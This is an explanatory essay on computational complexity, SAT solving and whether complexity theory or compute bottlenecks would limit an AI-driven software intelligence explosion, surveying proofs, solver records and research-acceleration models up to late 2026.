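*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. By early December 2026, nobody had published a proof either way. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons for the belief. Many people have looked for a fast SAT algorithm without success, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy at once.

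A proof that P ≠ NP is hard to find partly because three theorems rule out whole families of proof techniques. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) also describes how little researchers have proved about circuits of simple logic gates, which can compute whatever a program computes on inputs of a fixed size. For general circuits, the best lower bounds proved for specific functions are only slightly above three gates per input bit. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require showing that some problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than every fixed power of the input size.

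In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the *permanent* of an n × n table. If the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The proofs show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent with a number of gates polynomial in n. For n = 1,000, Anthropic's lower bound is about 3 million gates, if its unspecified constant is 1 and its logarithms have base 2. The table itself has a million entries, and the best known method needs about 2^1000 gates, so the theorem rules out very little of the range between them.

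In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 percent after these proofs. A day later he felt that a proof was "not far".

Learning whether P = NP might change little in practice. If P = NP, the fastest algorithm for satisfiability could still take n^100 steps, which is 10^200 for an input of size 100. If P ≠ NP, every solver takes more than polynomial time on some formulas, but those formulas may never come up in practice.

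### The exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP would still allow 3-SAT algorithms whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Theorists who wanted stronger conclusions assumed the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is some c > 0 such that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

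The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that do so. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

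The table compares OpenAI's worst-case bound, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives, with older ones. It leaves out polynomial factors.

| Method for 3-SAT | Steps for n variables | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer (1985) | 1.618^n | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| Best methods before October 2026 | about 1.31^n | about 5 × 10^11 |
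| OpenAI (October 2026) | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) | same as exhaustive search |

The bottom row gives the best of these bounds for extremely large n, but the worst for any formula that a computer can store. Stefan Szeider, one of the researchers behind the SAT time-leap experiment, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is just an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

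The result doesn't extend to all NP-complete problems either. The best guaranteed running time for the travelling salesman problem is still roughly 2^n for n cities. Translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

The refutation matters more for other limits that theorists had derived from ETH. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended the use of unproven assumptions, including a stronger form of ETH, arguing that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. The stronger form implied that calculating the edit distance between two texts of length n (the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other) takes about n² steps. That limit may still be correct, but the argument for it relies on an assumption that has now been refuted.

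### Why solvers can handle millions of variables

A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 combinations of values, a number with about 301,000 digits. CDCL solvers still solve many industrial formulas of that size because these formulas have structure.

Suppose a formula describes a chip with a million wires but only 30 inputs. Once the solver has set the inputs, propagation determines the value of every other wire. The solver therefore has at most 2^30 cases to check, about a billion, however many variables the formula has. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called a set of variables like these inputs a *backdoor*. Chips also consist of modules with few connections between them, so a clause the solver learns about one module stays useful when it changes values in the others.

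A circuit that multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers can be written as a Boolean formula with a few million variables. If the circuit's output is fixed to an RSA-2048 modulus, any solution to the formula gives the modulus's factors. No SAT solver comes close to finding one, although solvers routinely handle some industrial formulas that are at least as large.

Worst-case bounds describe only the hardest formula of each size, so they don't distinguish between a formula for verifying a chip and one for recovering a cryptographic key. Researchers have proposed several measures of a formula's structure, but none reliably predicts how long a CDCL solver will take.

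Fortnow argues in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely run into a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. This is probably true of everyday use, but partly because engineers learn which problems a solver can handle and stop trying the others. The winner of the 2022 SAT Competition failed to solve 119 of 400 instances, though the organisers choose the instances to be difficult.

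### The pigeonhole limit

One proven limit does affect real solvers. Suppose the shop wants to give each of three trainees their own desk but has only two desks, A and B. The variable 1A means "trainee 1 has desk A", and so on.

| Rule | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every trainee has a desk | 1A ∨ 1B, 2A ∨ 2B, 3A ∨ 3B |
| Nobody shares desk A | ¬1A ∨ ¬2A, ¬1A ∨ ¬3A, ¬2A ∨ ¬3A |
| Nobody shares desk B | ¬1B ∨ ¬2B, ¬1B ∨ ¬3B, ¬2B ∨ ¬3B |

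The fact that this is impossible is a case of the *pigeonhole principle*. *Resolution*, the proof system underlying CDCL, has one rule. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, the remaining literals of both form a new clause. A proof that the formula has no solution ends when this leaves an empty clause. It could start like this:

1. 1A ∨ 1B and ¬1A ∨ ¬2A give 1B ∨ ¬2A.
2. Adding ¬1B ∨ ¬3B gives ¬2A ∨ ¬3B.
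3. Adding 3A ∨ 3B gives ¬2A ∨ 3A.
4. Adding ¬2A ∨ ¬3A gives ¬2A, so trainee 2 can't have desk A.

Four similar steps rule out desk B for trainee 2. Two more steps combine these results with 2A ∨ 2B to reach the empty clause, so the proof takes ten steps.

With n desks and n + 1 trainees, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Armin Haken proved this in 1985, without relying on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. A person sees at once that 101 trainees won't fit at 100 desks, but resolution has no short clause for a fact like "only 40 desks are left". A straightforward resolution proof therefore has to deal separately with each set of desks that could be left, and the number of sets doubles with each extra desk.

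Every clause a CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution. When a plain CDCL solver reports that a formula has no solution, its run therefore contains a resolution proof, and it can't take fewer steps than the shortest such proof. Better guesses, restarts and clause deletion only change which proof the solver finds. Faster computers also help little with the pigeonhole problem, in which each person needs their own desk but there is one desk too few, because the work grows exponentially with the number of desks.

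*Symmetry breaking* avoids the limit. The two desks are interchangeable, so if any arrangement worked, swapping the labels A and B would give another. The solver can therefore add the clause ¬3A without changing whether a solution exists. Propagation then reaches a conflict without guessing, because trainee 3 must have desk B, so trainees 1 and 2 must both have desk A. For n desks, n(n − 1)/2 such clauses are enough, or 4,950 for 100 desks. Satsuma, the tool in the winning entry of the 2026 SAT Competition, adds clauses of this type automatically.

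*Cutting planes*, a stronger proof system that MILP solvers use, also works. It can add constraints and round the result. Let each variable be 1 if true and 0 if false. The rules for desk A become 1A + 2A ≤ 1, 1A + 3A ≤ 1 and 2A + 3A ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by two gives 1A + 2A + 3A ≤ 1.5, which rounds down to 1. The same goes for desk B, so at most two trainees have desks, but the first row of the table requires at least three. This argument stays short for any number of desks.

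Haken's bound thus applies to resolution, and a solver can avoid it by using a different method. Symmetry breaking, however, helps less if each trainee will accept only certain desks, and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes need exponentially long proofs for some other formulas.

### Random formulas

A solver has much less structure to exploit in random formulas. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each with or without a "not". Such formulas have no modules, few useful symmetries and no small set of inputs that determines the rest. They tend to be hardest at around 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half of them have a solution. A CDCL solver can fail on one with several hundred variables.

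Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all large random formulas with enough clauses per variable need exponentially long resolution proofs. The limit on resolution therefore applies to typical formulas in this class as well as the worst ones. Even so, Grace judged that solvers had improved faster on random formulas than on industrial ones. Local search, which changes one value at a time to satisfy more clauses, can find solutions without constructing a proof, though it can't show that none exist.

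### When even approximate answers are hard

Suppose a museum wants to place as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. Finding the minimum is NP-hard. A simple method is to pick an unguarded corridor, put a guard at each end, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. The chosen corridors share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one guard for each of them. The simple method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum.

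Guaranteeing a better ratio, even 1.99, is also NP-hard. This follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI proved in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture has similar consequences for many optimization problems. Fortnow's 2016 post had named both the conjecture and the stronger form of ETH. Less than eleven years later, the first had turned out to be true and the second false, so expert confidence alone is a weak basis for predicting what AI can't do.

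Like other NP-hardness results, inapproximability results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and they concern the worst cases. For a particular museum, a placement that uses the fewest possible guards may be easy to find.

### The argument against self-improving AI

Some critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion argue that problems of this kind would hold AI back. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made a version of this argument in the 2014 essay *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Naam thought designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. The difficulty might grow with the square or cube of the intelligence, or even exponentially, so each round of self-improvement would bring a smaller gain than the one before.

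A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an AI of intelligence L does L units of design work a year, and designing an AI of intelligence L takes work proportional to L^k. Each doubling of intelligence then takes 2^(k − 1) times as long as the one before. If k = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If k = 2 and the first doubling takes one year, the first ten doublings take 1,023 years in total.

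Complexity theory does not give a value for k, because its theorems concern precisely defined problems and nobody has precisely defined "design a mind of intelligence L". The closest evidence comes from records of software progress. In the Stockfish estimate from the previous section, each doubling takes 6 percent longer than the last. If intelligence means the amount of research that a fixed stock of computers can do, this corresponds to a k of about 1.08. The figure is uncertain and comes from one program, but it is far below the k of 2 that a square law would imply.

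Like a speedup, k depends on the unit of measurement. If L were measured on a scale like Elo, where each extra point takes a constant percentage more computing, the difficulty would be exponential for the same progress. Naam's premise could therefore be true on one scale without preventing rapid gains on another.

A broader form of the argument, which doesn't require a measure of intelligence, is that planning, design and proof all involve NP-hard problems, so an AI would face the same exponential growth in search time as people. If a problem with n variables requires searching 2^n possibilities, a mind 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. An AI's advantage over people would then be small, however it gained that advantage.

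### Gwern's replies

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answers this argument in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, partly by arguing that approximate answers are often enough. Chess is a good test because its hardness doesn't depend on a conjecture. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n × n board takes exponential time. Engines still far surpassed people on the ordinary board, because they only have to play better than their opponents. The nearly optimal travelling salesman tour of 1.9 million cities also supports this reply.

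But for some problems, settling for an approximate solution doesn't help. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes a result by Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students about colouring maps and networks. In terms of exam timetables, it means that even if three time slots are enough to avoid all clashes, finding a clash-free timetable with 100 slots, or any other fixed number, is NP-hard. For other problems, a nearly correct answer is useless, as with an encryption key that has one wrong digit or a proof that has one false step.

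Gwern also argues that an AI can change the problem. The shop could buy a third desk, a solver can count trainees instead of listing arrangements, and a thief who can't factor a bank's key may steal it instead. Similarly, AI developers replaced LSTMs with Transformers instead of looking for the best possible LSTM. This reply is strong for AI research because developers want a capable model and don't care how it works inside. It is weaker where someone else has set the problem, as when a mathematician has to settle a particular conjecture.

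The third reply is that small advantages can matter a great deal. At its strongest, Stockfish 8 gained only 62 Elo from eight times as much computing, the sort of diminishing return critics have in mind. But a 62-point advantage still gives the stronger side an expected score of 59 percent, and it would win a match of 101 games without draws about 96 percent of the time.

This works for contests, where being slightly better is enough to win the whole prize, but it doesn't show that an AI could improve itself quickly. In research, a 10 percent advantage gets 10 percent more work done at first, and whether the advantage grows depends on the returns to research effort. Gwern adds that an AI could use more computers or run more copies of itself, but that doesn't help in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of hardware is fixed.

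Together, the replies refute the claim that NP-hardness alone prevents AI from becoming far more capable than people. They don't show that progress would be fast, and some tasks, such as breaking a well-designed cipher, remain as hard as before.

### Lower bounds for training

Some theorems concern neural networks or the calculations inside them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that deciding whether a network with only three nodes can fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. Developers avoid this problem by using far larger networks, which are easier to train, and by accepting any parameter values that work well.

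Another result applies to methods that learn only from averages over many examples, which is roughly how gradient-based training works. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches in a secret group are on. A guess at the group that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, so these methods can't improve a guess step by step. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that they need exponentially many steps. But treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together takes little more than 100 examples and about a million steps. Like the limit on resolution for the pigeonhole principle, this limit applies only to a particular kind of method. A language model that can write and run a short program could solve the equations instead.

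The recent lower bound for matrix multiplication looks more relevant to training, but it leaves room for large savings. For exact products of 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the formula Maier gives puts the minimum at 500 million multiplications or divisions. The school method takes a trillion, so the bound doesn't rule out a 2,000-fold saving. Training also doesn't need exact products. Developers already round the numbers heavily, and a mixture of experts skips most of the network for each token. The bound for the Fourier transform is even less relevant, since ordinary Transformers don't need that transform.

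None of these theorems sets a minimum amount of computing for training a model to a given capability. Such a bound would need a mathematical definition of capability and would have to cover every possible design and training method. Proofs about general computation are far too weak for that, as the lower bound of about three gates per input shows. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about six billion operations per token, and no known theorem rules out reaching the same capability with a tiny fraction of that.

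## Whether AI-run research would accelerate

No known theorem limits how fast AI software can improve, so forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on models of how research works. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. Real research also takes experiments, large training runs and time, and software can't keep improving forever.

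### The Davidson-Houlden model

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after an AI company automated all its research. They assumed that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing stays fixed, so all further progress must come from better software. The model has four inputs:

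| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, determines how much progress speeds up if research labour suddenly doubles. The pace rises by a factor of 2^p, or about 1.23 at the median.

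Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on interviews. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes conversations in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software causes half of AI progress and more computing power the other half, so a fivefold speed-up overall means a tenfold speed-up in software. They chose a slightly lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems may already have found some of the easy improvements.

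Like Eth and Davidson, the model includes gains in capability when it counts doublings of software. With median inputs it runs like this:

1. **Set the starting pace.** Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. At eight times that pace, the first doubling takes 11 days.
2. **Calculate the next doubling.** Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, that factor is 0.966, so the second doubling takes about 3 percent less time.
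3. **Lower r.** After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software hits its limit.
4. **Repeat.** Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows after that.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. The table gives the probability of each amount of progress, measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace.

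| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. The probabilities are also conditional on full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 forecasting study that did not assume full automation, in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median experienced forecaster 8 percent, that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029.

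The next table shows how the result depends on r with the other inputs at their medians. A year of recent AI progress counts as eight doublings, because software doubled four times a year and caused half of the progress.

| r at the start | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of recent AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 2.4 | 82 | 10 |

In the median case, the feedback loop contributes little. A steady pace of eight times the recent one would bring 32 doublings in a year. The loop adds only about three more, because r drops below 1 after 15 doublings, in less than five months. At that point, progress is only a third faster than at the start. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r instead stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing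 else slowed it.

### The limits of software

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden guessed that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain, and they allowed a range from 100 to 1 million. They also estimated how far human learning is from the best possible:

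| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The first row has the widest range. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if we count one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, a network with that many parameters should train on about 2 million times as much data. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

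The low ends multiply to about 7,000 and the high ends to about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 billion because some of the gains may overlap. The total room for improvement is then between a million-fold and 10^16-fold, with a geometric midpoint of 100 billion-fold.

Solver records can't confirm that gains of that size are possible. Bixby's series for MILP solvers, one of the longest, shows a 6.4-million-fold gain over 32 years. But such records show that experts can badly underestimate how much improvement is still possible, as LP researchers did in the mid-1980s.

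How r changes as software approaches its limit matters as much as the limit itself. Davidson and Houlden model r as falling evenly, but they acknowledge that it could drop much earlier or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

### Whether faster computers drive better algorithms

The model holds computing fixed, a condition under which nobody has observed decades of software progress. In SAT, LP, chess and several other fields, algorithms improved while computers did, and often by similar amounts. The economist Robin Hanson found this puzzling in 2013. Huge companies make chips through tightly coordinated investment, whereas many small groups that copy one another develop algorithms. Hanson considered several explanations:

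- Both are digital technologies, which people can analyse with unusual precision.
- Better software tools speed up work on both.
- Better algorithms make better chips possible.
- Better chips make better algorithms possible, because researchers have plenty of ideas but can't try most of them until computers are fast enough.

Hanson thought the last explanation roughly matched what people said about designing algorithms. If it is right, algorithmic progress would slow down if the stock of computers stayed fixed, and AI would have less chance of improving itself dramatically.

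Faster computers could help by making it practical to run known methods that need a lot of computing, such as large neural networks, and by letting researchers test more ideas. A time-leap experiment can detect only the first of these effects. If a new SAT solver does well on a 1999 computer, its methods don't need a modern machine to run, but the developers may have needed one to find them. SATLUTION and the Stockfish project, for example, depend on huge numbers of tests.

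Hanson also predicted that algorithms for single processors would improve more slowly once the processors themselves improved more slowly, while parallel algorithms would keep up their pace. Processor cores have sped up much more slowly since about 2005. LP algorithms stalled around then, and progress in SAT slowed a few years later. MILP solvers, which can use several cores, kept up their pace until 2017. All three cases are compatible with the prediction, but they are weak evidence because there are only three and each slowdown has other possible causes.

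The gains in algorithms and hardware are also less alike than they seemed in 2013. Koch and colleagues found that LP algorithms improved less than half as much as computers, while MILP algorithms improved more than twice as much. Growing demand could explain such a rough similarity, since it increases spending on both chips and software. If so, a fixed stock of computers would not necessarily slow progress in algorithms.

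### How well researchers can replace computing

More researchers could design experiments more carefully or predict which ones aren't worth running, but eventually they have to test their ideas. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is 2, a company minimizing its costs uses 2 percent more computing per researcher, but if σ is 0.5, it uses only half a percent more.

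The usual formula for research output is

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight of computing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much output grows if γ is one half, K stays fixed and AI multiplies the research labour.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
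|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a σ of about 0.83, at which even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is still well above the simulation's median initial speed-up of 8. If σ were 0.5, the ceiling would be 2, at the very bottom of the simulation's range, so the size of σ matters and not only whether it is below 1.

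Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ means for the feedback condition:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must still exceed 1 after it has been multiplied by labour's share of research, 1 − γ.
- If σ is below 1, computing eventually caps research output. Progress can then accelerate without end only if improvements get easier to find as software improves.

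Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. The condition for σ = 1 is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share at about two thirds, which reduces their estimate of r for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also set σ to 1, but give labour a share of one half and raise r to allow for post-training and better capabilities.

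### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined computing and staff between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their main version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means researchers can easily replace computing.

Their second version measured computing by the number of *frontier experiments* it could support, meaning test runs about as large as the training runs for the company's biggest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

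The same behaviour can give both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and the company's computing per researcher and its largest training run both grow 100-fold. A frontier experiment now uses 100 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per researcher | Implied σ |
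|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | a tenth | 100 times | 2 |
| Frontier experiments | 10 times | unchanged | 0 |

The company's response to prices seems strong when measured in computing, but it is zero when measured in frontier experiments. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models.

The available data aren't enough to determine whether AI-run research would accelerate. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 percent of the computing for research and development and final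 training runs used 10 percent.

The main estimate is fragile too. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe this as a similar result, but 1 is the value that separates their favourable case from their unfavourable one.

Better software might also relieve a shortage of computing. If an improvement halves the computing each experiment needs, the same computers can run twice as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu exclude this possibility in their second version by assuming that more efficient software increases the demands of frontier experiments by the same factor. But a company could keep its largest models at the same level while it reduced the computing that experiments need.

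Researchers might also learn more from small experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and further research could improve their methods for doing so. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

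Time is a separate constraint, because a training run can take three months or more and some discoveries have to come before others. Davidson and Houlden tested whether long training runs matter by using part of the software gains to shorten them, and their probabilities barely changed. Epoch AI argues in *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* that coordinating many researchers has rarely been the main bottleneck. It could become one if research labour suddenly grew very fast.

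### Gains that need larger training runs

Ho thinks the size of the final training runs is another bottleneck. In the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, most of the measured gain in efficiency appeared only because training budgets grew. Models of the feedback loop count such gains as results of research, so they may overstate what research can achieve with fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues show the problem with two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training:

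- Without scale dependence: capability = A × T
- With extreme scale dependence: capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T stays at 100 while A rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises from 10,000 to 100,000 under the first formula. Under the second, it stays at 10,000 until someone builds more computers.

But the historical record may make this problem look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit larger computers because they were getting larger computers. A company that expects its computing to grow fivefold next year has little reason to look for methods that work best at this year's scale. Similarly, hardly anyone tries to improve chess engines for slow computers. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have a strong reason to look for improvements that work at that scale. Ho accepts that such improvements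 may exist but suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found more of them.

Better data might also avoid the bottleneck. Ho mentions that an explosion could come from better environments for reinforcement learning, which are the tasks and automatic checks that a model practises on. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design these environments, while better filtering of ordinary text is probably a one-time gain.

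Ho came to consider a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible. He gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. That is roughly five years of progress in one year in Davidson and Houlden's units, and their results imply a probability between 18 and 57 percent.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to automate their own research, which provides more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

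Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

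Google's finding doesn't show whether r is above 1. The feedback condition applies to research that AI has taken over, but at Google people still limited the pace. If AI did 12 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 14 percent faster. At that stage, the trend could be nearly steady whether r was high or low. The report does show that AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research.

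In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both accounts may be right, because the October report covered only the first of four models. But a faster release schedule doesn't show how fast capabilities grew, and nobody can convert "a major factor" into a value of r.

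METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates ranged from four to seven months, so progress on such tasks may have sped up. However, the time horizon measures only results, while r compares results with research effort. Computing, staff and the use of AI assistants all grew over the same period.

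Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds time horizons to a model of research. In this model, research accelerates only if AI keeps taking over research tasks, because the remaining human work would otherwise limit the pace. AI must also do more work per unit of computing, because a fixed stock of computers would otherwise be spread over too many tasks.

Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Acceleration requires both to be above 1, and they were in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of them. A faster-growing time horizon raises the returns for taking over tasks, which were already high, so METR's result should change this forecast only slightly.

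AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI cuts the computing for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by just under half, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts where results are easy to check, which is also where AI has done best with solvers.

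Cunningham and colleagues also tried to test the whole loop with company data. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, while Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

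However, the 15 percent threshold applies only if r is 1. If r were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, which the reported gain would just meet. If r were 0.5, it would rise to about 31 percent. The comparison therefore requires a value of r from another source.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

More data of this kind would not separate the effects of labour and computing, so Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments in 2025. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they achieve. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in larger ones. They also called for controlled experiments to measure how much progress comes from better data. They acknowledged that few organisations could afford such tests at the scale of the leading models.

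Researchers have since run small versions of some of these experiments, including Gundlach and colleagues' training runs and Patel and Han's test of old and new data. Patel and Han found that data mattered more, but the implications are disputed. Ho and Whitfill had expected such a result to make an explosion less likely, but Ho later argued that better data might get around the limit on training runs.

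The test with random computing budgets bears most directly on σ. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run one.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey of managers, but it covers only doublings, which are too small to reveal much about σ. With the weights used in the earlier table, twice the labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. Ordinary differences between research teams could easily hide gaps that small. With 100 times the labour, output rises by a factor of 2, 10 or 30 for the same values of σ. A company cannot multiply its human staff 100-fold for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents while keeping their budget for experiments fixed.
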